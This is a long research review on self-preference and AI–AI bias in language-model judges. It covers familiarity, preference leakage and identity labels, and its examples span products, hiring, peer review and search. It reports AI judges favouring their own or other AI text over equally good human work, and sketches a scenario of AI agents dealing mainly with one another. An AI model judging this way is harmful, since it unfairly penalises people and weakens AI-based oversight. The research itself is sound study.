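Suppose a text begins "The soup" and the model gives the next three words, "was too hot", probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2 in turn. Their product is 1/64. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities, which for these three words is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. If the last word were "proud", with a probability of 1/2,000, the product would be 1/64,000 and the perplexity would be 40.

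For a text of *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, the formula is:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*)

A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a fairly high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Another model's text can also have low perplexity for it if the two models assign similar probabilities. The familiarity explanation therefore predicts that a judge will favour unsurprising text, and that authorship will make no difference when two texts are equally unsurprising.

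Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They first measured self-preference in eight judges. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. This 52-point gap was the largest of the eight, while three of the smaller models slightly disfavoured their own answers.

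The researchers then sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared each judge's votes with the human votes. Four of the six judges they could test, including Vicuna-13B, favoured the less surprising answer more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four judges voted similarly whether or not the pair included their own answer. We would expect this result if the judges favoured familiar text, and it is hard to explain if they were responding to authorship.

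However, Wataoka and colleagues could not test whether familiarity explains the 52-point bias of GPT-4, the most biased judge, because OpenAI does not disclose the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. They added several Llama models, up to Llama 3.1, and found that these also favoured unsurprising answers more than people did. But the dataset had no human votes on these models' own answers, so they could not separate the effect of familiarity from that of authorship.

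The older model oasst-pythia-12b was one of the four that favoured unsurprising text. Its own answers were less surprising to it than other models' answers, yet it did not favour them overall. In Yang and colleagues' study, nine of the 20 models disfavoured their own answers. If models generally find their own text unsurprising, familiarity alone should push them all towards it, so something else must cancel the effect in some models.

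Two studies from 2026 suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* sorted outputs into quarters by their perplexity for each judge. In the lowest-perplexity quarter, judges still favoured their own outputs on programming tasks, with a self-preference ratio of 1.48 (1 means no self-preference). On health questions the ratio was only 1.03. The comparison is rough, because a judge's own outputs may have the lowest perplexity even within that quarter.

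*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined language bias, using M-Prometheus-14B to judge answers in English and Chinese. The correlation between perplexity and preference was between −0.3 and −0.4, so perplexity accounted for at most about a sixth of the variation in the judge's preferences. With the difference in perplexity held constant, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. The judge therefore responded to features of a text that perplexity does not capture, but the experiment did not test whether authorship is one of them.

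### Shared taste

Developers train a model to write answers that people rate highly, and the model may apply what it learned when it judges. If it learned to open with a caution or to explain its assumptions, it may reward those habits in any author's text. It would then favour its own text because that text shares the style it rewards.

In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. The researchers suggest that a model that closely follows its developer's policies may choose between answers of similar quality by how well they fit those policies.

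Taste can explain a model's bias against its own text more easily than familiarity can, because the standards a model applies as a judge may differ from its habits as a writer. A person who writes long sentences, for example, may prefer to read short ones. But taste is also harder to refute as an explanation, because it can fit a bias in either direction unless researchers first establish what the judge's taste is.

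Taste and familiarity are also hard to separate, because training a model towards a style makes text in that style more predictable to it. To separate them, researchers would need unpredictable texts in a style the judge prefers, or predictable texts in a style it rates poorly. Chae and colleagues' experiment with story ingredients left little room for differences in wording, and the judges showed no general preference for their own choices. This would make sense if much of self-preference depends on how a text is written, but it does not show whether familiarity or taste is responsible.

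### Students and relatives

A better test of taste uses texts that another author wrote in the judge's style. Developers create many such texts when they train one model, the student, on another's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether judges favour their own students in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

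The preference leakage score compares how two judges rate each other's students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins over Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average for GPT-4o's student is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of this 20% and the equivalent figure for Gemini and its student.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% when the judges were GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% when they were Llama and Gemini. With Qwen students, the scores for these pairs were 27.9% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was only −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students, but these two judges may have similar preferences. The score measures disagreement between judges, so it would not show a bias that both had towards both students.

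The score also fell as the relationship became more distant. In these tests the students were Mistral models, and the judges came from the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Average preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
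| Same company's models, different series | 2.8% |

The judges showed this favouritism even though they could not reliably identify their students' answers. When Li and colleagues gave the judges single answers and asked whether a related student had written each one, accuracy was between 41% and 53%. With pairs of answers, it was between 30% and 52%. Yet the answers did carry a recognisable style, since a small classifier trained for the purpose correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

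To find out which features mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge in this test. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 17.5% before rewriting. It fell to 9.0% when the rewriting removed the students' style, to 9.8% when it removed their formatting, and to 11.2% when it changed their wording. The score for Llama and Gemini fell less, from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively. Style and formatting therefore explain a good part of the preference, though the rewriting model will also have introduced habits of its own.

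The bias was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and other tasks where several answers might be acceptable. This fits an explanation based on taste, because taste matters more where there is no correct answer. The training method also affected the bias. The average score was 23.6% when the students learned by imitating complete answers and 5.2% when they learned only from a judge's choices between pairs of answers. A student picks up much more of the teacher's style by imitating its answers than by learning from its choices.

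Models can also be similar without one having trained the other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the argument to similarity in general. It measures similarity by comparing the answers that judges such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 give on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with those of a wide range of other models. A judge may favour a similar model because the two make the same mistakes, even if they write very differently.

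Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found that models that process images as well as text can favour related models. They had 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for reference and once without. The researchers adjusted the average scores for each judge's generosity and each model's overall caption scores, to see whether a judge rated a model's captions unusually high compared with the other judges.

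All 12 models rated their own captions unusually high, both with and without the reference captions. With the references, the models' departure from the other judges ranged from 0.49 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL 7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5 8B. Because these scores are in standard deviations rather than points, a small bonus can produce a large score if the other judges agree closely.

Some judges also favoured related models. Of the 12 ratings that the study's four Qwen-based models gave one another, nine were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models in its family, which had inherited parts of its design or training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favoured each other. Koyama and colleagues could not determine why, because the companies do not disclose enough about how they trained the models.

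Koyama and colleagues suspect that judges favour captions they find probable, as Wataoka and colleagues found for text, but they did not test this directly. One of their examples suggests another explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture, then gave this caption full marks, while most of the other judges scored it below their own averages. Gemini may have misread the image in the same way when writing the caption and when judging it, in which case it might have rewarded any caption that mentioned the beekeeper.

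### How later training separates a model's text from others'

Familiarity and recognition may be more closely connected than the experiments so far suggest. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), a study of how models respond to other AI systems' opinions, cites evidence that post-training creates a distinction between a model's own text and other models' text.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, or how undecided a model is about the next word, while five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, was more certain about what came next when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. Because this held for all five models, it cannot be explained by one model writing more predictable text than the rest. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference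 when reading the same answers.

The researchers also tested published versions of OLMo 3 32B from successive stages of training. The base model was no more certain when reading its own text than when reading text by others. After training on sample answers, it was more certain about its own text, but only when that text appeared in the part of a conversation reserved for the model's replies. Training on preferences between pairs of answers extended the effect to text elsewhere in the conversation, including the user's message, where a judge normally reads the candidates. Further training with automatically checked rewards widened the difference.

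The effect also varied with size among chat models from several families. It was almost absent at around 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion. Roytburg and colleagues found a similar increase in self-preference among Qwen models. But entropy measures only how uncertain a model is, and G. and Lindsey did not test whether a model that is more certain about a text also rates it more highly.

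Self-preference seems to come partly from familiarity. Researchers found a pattern of activity inside Llama 3.1 70B that tracks how surprising the latest word is. Changing that activity to indicate more surprise made the model less certain about the next word, and changing it to indicate less surprise had the opposite effect. A model could therefore respond differently to its own text simply because that text is less surprising to it.

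The ability to report authorship seems to work differently. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food but supplied the first words of its answer, "Haggis is". They then asked whether someone had inserted those words, and the model often reported that someone had. When they replaced its internal record of the question with the record of a question about haggis, it mostly stopped reporting the insertion. The part of this change related to surprise did not affect the report. The model was apparently comparing the answer with the one it had planned.

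This evidence suggests that a model can react to its own text through one mechanism and report having written it through another. G. and Lindsey suggest that this may reconcile Wataoka and colleagues' findings with an earlier experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery, in which perplexity was a poor guide to whether Llama 3 8B claimed a text as its own. The comparison with judging is imperfect because Llama had just formed an intention about its answer, whereas a judge usually reads finished texts that it may have written in a separate conversation. G. and Lindsey also note that the models they compared are much less capable than the best ones.

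### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations can be true together. Kinship describes which authors a judge favours, and familiarity, taste or shared mistakes could explain why. Recognition conflicts with them only if it is claimed to be the only cause. The label experiment shows that information about authorship can affect a verdict, but Li and colleagues' judges favoured their students without being able to identify them reliably. Both results are compatible with a judge that favours a text partly for its style and partly because it recognises who wrote it.

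| Explanation | Prediction for another author's text that resembles the judge's own | Prediction for the judge's own text after rewording that keeps its meaning | Compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The judge favours it only if it mistakes it for its own | The preference disappears if the judge no longer recognises the text | All the others, unless recognition is the only cause |
| Familiarity | The judge favours it if it finds the wording equally unsurprising | The preference weakens if the new wording is more surprising | All the others; it may also contribute to recognition |
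| Shared taste | The judge favours it if it has the style the judge rates highly | The preference weakens if the rewording removes that style | All the others; hard to separate from familiarity |
| Shared mistakes | The judge favours it if it contains an error the judge would also make | The preference remains, because the error remains | All the others |
| Kinship | The judge favours it more if the author's training is closely related to its own | The preference weakens if it depends on inherited style, but not if it depends on inherited mistakes | All the others; it needs at least one of them to explain how it works |

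## Choosing options described by AI over options described by people

A judge that likes AI-written prose may also favour whatever the prose describes. This matters outside research because shoppers, employers and editors use descriptions to choose products, applicants and papers. AI-text preference is the tendency to choose an option because a language model wrote its description, when the judge isn't told who wrote it. Laurito and colleagues call it AI–AI bias, and their experiments on products, scientific papers and films are the best-known evidence for it.

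### Products, papers and films

The experiments adapt a classic test for discrimination. In a Swedish study, researchers sent employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names, so that only the name could explain a difference in treatment. Laurito and colleagues also kept the item the same, but they varied the text describing it, using one description written by a person and one by an AI, and did not name the author of either.

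They collected 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then wrote descriptions of the same items. For each product, the models received the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human-written advertisement, leaving out the promotional language. For each paper, the models received the full text without the abstract, and a target length, because otherwise they wrote abstracts two or three times as long as the originals. For each film, they received only the title and year, so they had to supply the plot from memory.

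The same five models then acted as judges. Each judge read two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by an AI, presented as separate options. It then recommended a product to buy, a paper for a literature review or a film to purchase. The researchers asked for the better item, not the better text. They showed every pair in both orders to offset position bias and excluded answers without a clear choice.

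For comparison, 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, read pairs in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the AI description. They could choose the item they preferred or say they had no preference, and they didn't know who had written each description. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the AI description.

| Item | Writer of the AI description | People | Language models | Difference in points |
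|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

For products, the models usually chose the option described by AI, while people usually did not. For papers and films described by GPT-4, people also leaned towards the AI description, but less strongly than the models did. For films described by GPT-3.5, people and models chose almost identically.

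The film results are also the least stable. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the published figures from the researchers' public records, which contain 93 papers rather than 100. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film descriptions over those written by people 54% of the time in one run, 66% in another and 70% in the run behind the published figure. In that last run, it failed to make a valid choice in 142 of 500 trials. Using the lowest of the three figures would lower the models' 70% average by about three points, narrowing the gap with people but not closing it.

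### Bias or better writing

Both descriptions in a pair concern the same item, so the item cannot explain why a judge prefers one. But the descriptions can give different information about it. For example, two advertisements might describe the same kettle, with only one mentioning that it switches itself off. A shopper who thinks they describe different kettles has a good reason to choose the one whose advertisement mentions this feature.

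Laurito and colleagues count models' preference for AI-described items as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's. They reason that any real sign of quality in a text should influence human readers too, so the human rate sets an upper limit on how much of the models' preference can be explained by quality.

That limit comes from only six readers for each type of item, so one or two people with unusual tastes could shift a percentage considerably. The readers were also research assistants rather than customers, and the researchers call the test preliminary. A gap of 53 points would probably survive a larger sample, but gaps of 11 to 17 points might not. The limit could also be too low if people skim and miss useful details that a model takes into account.

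PNAS, which published the study, also printed a letter about it, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025). Yu argued that because the experiments named no author, the judges may have responded to a style that current models favour, not to AI authorship. Yu also suggested that AI prose may be more polished than human prose, especially prose by amateurs, in which case part of the preference would reflect real quality. If training teaches models to communicate effectively, their choices might reflect the effectiveness of the writing rather than prejudice.

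In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that experts typically write product descriptions and scientific abstracts, since online sellers often hire professionals and scientists work hard on their abstracts. Wikipedia volunteers wrote the film summaries, but many other sites reuse them. The researchers also questioned what "effective" means once human readers are no longer the standard. A text could be effective with AI buyers but not with people, which is the risk they set out to study.

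They largely accept Yu's point about style. They regard identity as a useful way to think about the experiment, but agree that the judges may be reacting to characteristic features of AI prose. They compare this to a halo effect, in which one attractive quality makes everything else about a thing seem better. They maintain that judging this way would still be a mistake, because an advertisement's style is poor evidence about the product.

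Their reply is most convincing for products, because people mostly did not choose the AI-described ones. It is weaker for papers and films, where people shared some of the models' preference, and Yu's explanation could account for the shared part. Wikipedia's editors also write about films to inform readers rather than to sell the film. Neither the letter nor the reply includes measurements of the texts' style, though both recommend further work to separate style from other causes. The cause makes little practical difference to a human seller, because the AI buyer chooses the AI-written description either way.

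### A penalty on signs of the author's background

Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that judges may also be penalising signs of the author's race, class, gender or nationality, which human writing sometimes contains. They cite research in which language models made racist decisions about people because of their dialect. If AI descriptions lack such signs, a judge that penalises them will choose the AI description more often, even if it doesn't like AI prose.

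The researchers think this penalty and a separate reaction to AI prose probably both contribute, but they cannot separate the two with their data. A follow-up could compare human texts that contain signs of a marginalised background with human texts that do not. If the penalty were the whole explanation, the models would prefer AI descriptions only to human texts with those signs.

Who is harmed would depend on why models prefer AI-written descriptions. If they favor AI prose itself, everyone who writes without AI is at a disadvantage. If they penalize social markers, the harm would fall mainly on groups that already face discrimination, who may also have the least access to the best models.

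### A taste that the models share

The same five models wrote and judged the descriptions, so the results also show whether each model preferred its own. Żatuchin compared how often a judge chose its own description and how often it chose another model's when the alternative was written by a human. The rates were 78.8% and 77.5% for products, 60.5% and 61.5% for papers, and 67.4% and 62.0% for films. There were only four cases out of 15 in which a model's descriptions did best with the model that had written them.

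To test whether these differences could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned the judges' identities in all 120 possible ways, for example by counting GPT-4's results as Llama's, and recalculated the advantage each time. Across the three types of item, the real advantage for a model's own descriptions was 1.9 points, and 17 of the 120 assignments gave an advantage at least that large. The data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of almost 5 points, which rules out an own-model effect large enough to explain why models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 53 points more often than people did.

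Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. However, the calculation uses the original researchers' public counts, so anyone can check it.

The comparison is indirect because no judge chose between its own description and another model's. It also covers only models released by 2024. No one seems to have published a repeat of the product, paper and film experiments on models from 2026, so it is unknown how today's best models would choose.

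### Screening job applicants

Job applicants increasingly use language models to improve their résumés, and employers use them to screen the results. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied this combination with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools became common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the remaining text. They then showed the same model both summaries in random order, presented as two candidates, and asked which was stronger.

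The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the applicant's, in percentage points. The adjusted figures estimate what the gap would be if the two summaries matched on length, tone, types of words and similarity to the rest of the résumé. All figures come from a 2026 revision of the paper.

| Judge | New summary, raw gap | New summary, adjusted gap | Revised summary, raw gap | Revised summary, adjusted gap |
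|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 90.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6 | 67.9 | 88.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.0 | 66.9 | 91.2 | 63.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 50.2 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −11.0 | −5.9 |

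The figure of 97.6 for GPT-4o is the gap, in percentage points, between how often it chose its own summary (98.8% of pairs) and how often it chose the applicant's (1.2%). The paper describes the largest gap as a model being 98% more likely to select its own résumé, but 98.8% is about 80 times 1.2%. A conference abstract that Xu and colleagues published in October 2025 gives self-preference rates of 68% to 92%, while the later version gives 67% to 82% for the larger models after adjustment. Accounts that disagree may be based on different versions.

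The raw gaps overstate any bias because the new summaries often contained more information. In one example, the applicant asked for a customer service job and mentioned a friendly attitude. GPT-4o's version added a degree, two languages, several earlier jobs and good customer satisfaction ratings, all taken from elsewhere in the résumé. The judge saw only the summaries and had instructions to consider skills and experience, so it had a legitimate reason to prefer the fuller one. A quarter of the applicants' own summaries had 32 words or fewer, and the shortest had three.

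To address this, the researchers also asked each model to polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing facts (last two columns). GPT-4o's revision of one summary kept the same three opening adjectives and the same 20 years in customer service, and mostly turned fragments into full sentences. The preference weakened, but GPT-4o still chose its revision in about 90% of pairs. A revision may be clearer than the original, since that was its purpose. The adjusted gap of 48.7 points allows for some of that, but it relies on counts of word types and similarity scores, which are only rough measures of quality.

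Xu and colleagues also paid 18 people to rate summaries, with three people rating each pair and each person rating 30 pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own new summaries, even when the raters preferred the applicant's. But the raters had the whole résumé and decided which summary represented it better, while the models decided which candidate seemed stronger. The models could therefore choose a summary that the raters rejected for overselling the applicant.

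Human employers may also favor AI writing. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and increased hiring. The fairest measure of an AI screener's bias would therefore be how much more it favors AI-written résumés than a human recruiter does. The raters in the hiring study provide only part of that comparison.

The study presents its findings as self-preference, but a judge's choice of its own text over a human's cannot establish that. No judge compared a human summary with another model's, so judges might have chosen another model's summary over the applicant's just as readily.

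Judges did not always favour their own summaries over other models'. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over Llama 3.3 70B's by 69 points and over GPT-4o's by 28. GPT-4o favoured its own over Llama's by 45 points, but favoured DeepSeek's over its own by 39, a wider margin than DeepSeek gave in the same comparison. Llama had little preference either way. This pattern looks like a shared judgment about which model writes the best summaries, similar to what Żatuchin found with products.

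After adjustment, DeepSeek still favoured its own summaries by 12 to 16 points, GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek's by 18 points, and the other gaps were 5 points or less. When the researchers used the human ratings as the standard of quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over those of other models.

### Who gets the interview

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. In each round they entered five applicants twice, once with the applicant's own summary and once with a summary written by the judge. The judge then chose four of the ten entries for interview. An unbiased judge would on average choose two entries of each kind.

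In all 24 occupations, candidates with AI summaries got more than their share of shortlist places over 30 rounds. Their advantage was largest in sales and accounting, and smallest in the automobile and agriculture categories. The researchers report that candidates who used the judge's own model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written summaries.

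That wording may understate the effect, as the wording about GPT-4o did, because the accompanying chart plots the AI percentage minus the human percentage. If these are percentages of the four places, a gap of 60 points means that AI summaries took four times as many places as human summaries (3.2 against 0.8). A gap of 23 points would mean about 2.5 places against 1.5.

The simulation exaggerates the effect on real hiring in one respect, because a real screener usually also sees the applicant's work history and education, which would be the same whoever wrote the summary. No candidate in the simulation used a model other than the employer's, so it doesn't show whether applicants need to use that same model to benefit. If models favor the same style, anyone who used a capable model would get most of the advantage. Xu and colleagues warn that repeated hiring rounds could still entrench the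 style that the leading models prefer, though they also tested remedies that reduced the bias.

### Scientific papers and their reviewers

Peer review is a harder test because a reviewer assesses a whole paper instead of a few sentences. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference using 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. DeepSeek models wrote competing papers from the human-written papers' keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then played all the roles in the review process, including three reviewers and the area chair who weighs their reports.

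When comparing papers on the same topic, the AI reviewer preferred the AI-written paper 66% of the time and the human-written paper 26% of the time. Human annotators did not share this preference. The researchers traced it partly to style, because the AI papers were more concise and used more varied and complex language. The AI reviewer also kept giving low scores to human papers with critical content, such as discussions of risk or fairness, even after several revisions, although the annotators considered those papers valuable.

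DeepSeek-R1 was a moderately good reviewer of human work. On 100 other submissions, its verdicts matched the conference's decisions 73.7% of the time. But the AI-written papers had an unusual advantage, since the system that produced them predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. Invented results can be as neat as the writer likes, and a reviewer that only reads the paper cannot check them directly. Some of the 66% may therefore reflect a preference for neat findings rather than AI prose.

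Evidence from real conferences points the other way. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairings of a paper with a review from ICLR and two similar conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model, and classed a text as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. These were the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

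| Paper | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards all papers, but not especially lenient towards AI-assisted ones once the researchers controlled for paper quality. Without that control, AI-assisted papers appeared to gain an extra 0.38 points from AI-assisted reviews, even in comparisons within the same subject area. This happened because AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

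Suppose an AI-assisted review adds 0.2 points to a strong paper's score and 0.8 to a weak one's, whether or not the paper was written with AI. If 20% of human papers and 70% of AI-assisted papers are weak, human papers gain 0.32 points on average and AI-assisted papers gain 0.62. AI-assisted papers then appear to receive a bonus of 0.3 points, even though the use of AI to write a paper had no effect on its review.

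*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also reports that language models gave higher ratings than human reviewers did. In its sample of ICLR paper reviews, phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by a Qwen model and 16 of 50 by a GPT model, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

Leniency towards weak papers cannot fully explain the simulation's results, however. It narrows the gap between the scores of weak and strong papers, but does not by itself put a worse paper ahead of a better one. The two studies' findings can both be correct because the studies examined different conditions. Sharma and colleagues mostly studied people who had some help from a model, reviewing papers that were also written with some help. In the simulation, models wrote and reviewed all the papers. Sharma and colleagues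 also used a model to generate entire reviews. These hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones, whereas people who used a model as an aid were much less lenient.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) used language models to rewrite papers while preserving their research content, and found that the changes in language could alter the outcome of an AI review. The present evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about fully automated review than about human reviewers who use a model for assistance.

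### What a search engine puts first

Many modern search systems use dense retrieval, which converts a query and each passage into lists of numbers, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier work by Dai and colleagues, who found that such systems rank AI-written passages above human-written passages with the same meaning. They called this source bias. Other researchers have found similar preferences for AI-generated images and videos.

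One proposed cause is that the systems treat low perplexity, or unsurprising wording, as a sign of relevance. The 2026 study examines when the bias appears and how fine-tuning affects it. If a dense retriever, which writes no verdicts and does not present itself as an assistant, favours AI text, then a system can have this kind of preference without recognising another AI or having any idea of its own identity.

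In many search products, a language model then reads the retrieved passages and writes an answer. Żatuchin re-analysed results by Tan and colleagues, who gave four models a question with two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. The preference for the AI passage was about 15 points stronger when the reading model had written it. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question contains the answer it would give anyway, so the model may favour the passage for its content rather than its prose. In the product experiment, by contrast, both descriptions drew on the same facts.

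According to Żatuchin's literature review, Wu and colleagues derived rules describing which web content Gemini, GPT and Claude prefer to use, and found that 79% to 84% of the rules were common to all three. Rewriting a website's pages to suit one of these systems would therefore make the others more likely to use them too.

### The gate tax

Laurito and colleagues describe two ways in which a preference for AI text could harm people economically. In the more conservative scenario, AI systems remain assistants, but companies and institutions use them to sort through large numbers of applications, offers and proposals. People then have to pay for a good language model to get past this screening, a cost the researchers call a "gate tax". They are paying to avoid an error in someone else's software, and those who cannot or will not pay lose opportunities.

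The size of the tax depends on how good a model people need. If judges have similar preferences, the tax is smaller because applicants do not have to guess which model an employer uses. But better models may still get better results. In the product experiment, the five judges chose GPT-4's descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5's 55% to 76% of the time. If everyone used the best model, they would all pay for it without gaining an advantage over one another.

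The more speculative scenario involves AI agents that trade on their own account, or firms built closely around their own models. If they kept the best models to themselves, ordinary people could not overcome the bias by paying to have those models write their offers. Agents that favoured AI-written offers would increasingly deal with one another, and human workers and sellers would gradually lose business.

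Competition may not eliminate AI buyers' bias toward products described by AI. Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition, employers who discriminate lose their influence over time. An AI buyer that chose worse products because of their descriptions would likewise waste money, giving its owner a reason to replace it. But Laurito and colleagues point to more recent economic models, which allow for imperfect markets and limited rationality and show how discrimination can persist. Its effects can also accumulate. People who lose sales have less capital for the next venture, AI firms that trade mainly with each other form closed networks, and the resulting differences between groups can become a reason for further discrimination.

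None of the experiments tested these longer-term effects, but the design of the product experiment suggests a limit to how far competition can correct the bias. Both descriptions referred to the same product, so a buyer who chose based on the writing would have received the same goods either way. When rival products are equally good, a biased buyer is no worse off and has no reason to notice the bias, but the seller with the human-written description loses the sale.

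## Favouring one's own name, maker and field

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt did not say who the judge was or who had written the text. In real use, a model often has this information, because its system prompt gives its name and the material it assesses may mention AI companies or products. To test how this information affects judgments, researchers change only the identity labels, which are statements in the prompt about who wrote a text or who the judge is.

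### Sorting pleasant and unpleasant words

Lehr and colleagues ran 72 experiments of this kind, with about 41,000 queries to eight models. Most of the experiments used a word-pairing task that resembles psychologists' tests of unspoken attitudes. The prompt lists eight pleasant words, such as "love" and "wonderful", and eight unpleasant ones, such as "war" and "failure". After each word the model must write one of two names, for example GPT or Gemini. The model's score is the share of words it sorts in its own favour, by giving its own name to a pleasant word or the rival's name to an unpleasant one. A model with no preference would average 0.5.

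On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o favoured itself, scoring 0.90 against Claude and 0.98 against Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured themselves, with scores between 0.87 and 0.97. But GPT-4o scored only 0.51 and 0.53 on the same task through the API, where no system prompt included its name.

Those averages near 0.5 came from lopsided answers that largely cancelled out. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.93 on a scale from −1 (every word sorted in the rival's favour) to 1 (every word sorted in the model's own favour). That is close to the maximum, so GPT-4o must usually have given one name nearly all the pleasant words and the other nearly all the unpleasant ones. Against Claude, it favoured its own name in 120 answers and Claude's in 118, with two ties. The task seems to turn even a slight leaning into a lopsided answer, so a score of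 0.94 shows that a model nearly always leans the same way, but not how strongly.

One sentence in the system prompt, such as "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", was enough to determine which name the model favoured. The researchers gave each model either its true name or the name of the other model in the comparison. The scores below always refer to the model's true name.

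| Model | Compared with | Score when given its true name | Score when given the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 0.94 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 0.91 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Llama | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek | 0.91 | 0.39 |
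| GPT-4o | Kingo | 0.92 | 0.001 |

The researchers invented Kingo and its supposed maker, Ramp AI, so that the models' training data could not have contained anything good or bad about it. GPT-4o still gave Kingo almost every pleasant word when the prompt identified GPT-4o as Kingo. A false name weakened the models' preference for their true names in every case but did not always reverse it. Gemini and DeepSeek still leaned slightly towards their true names in two comparisons.

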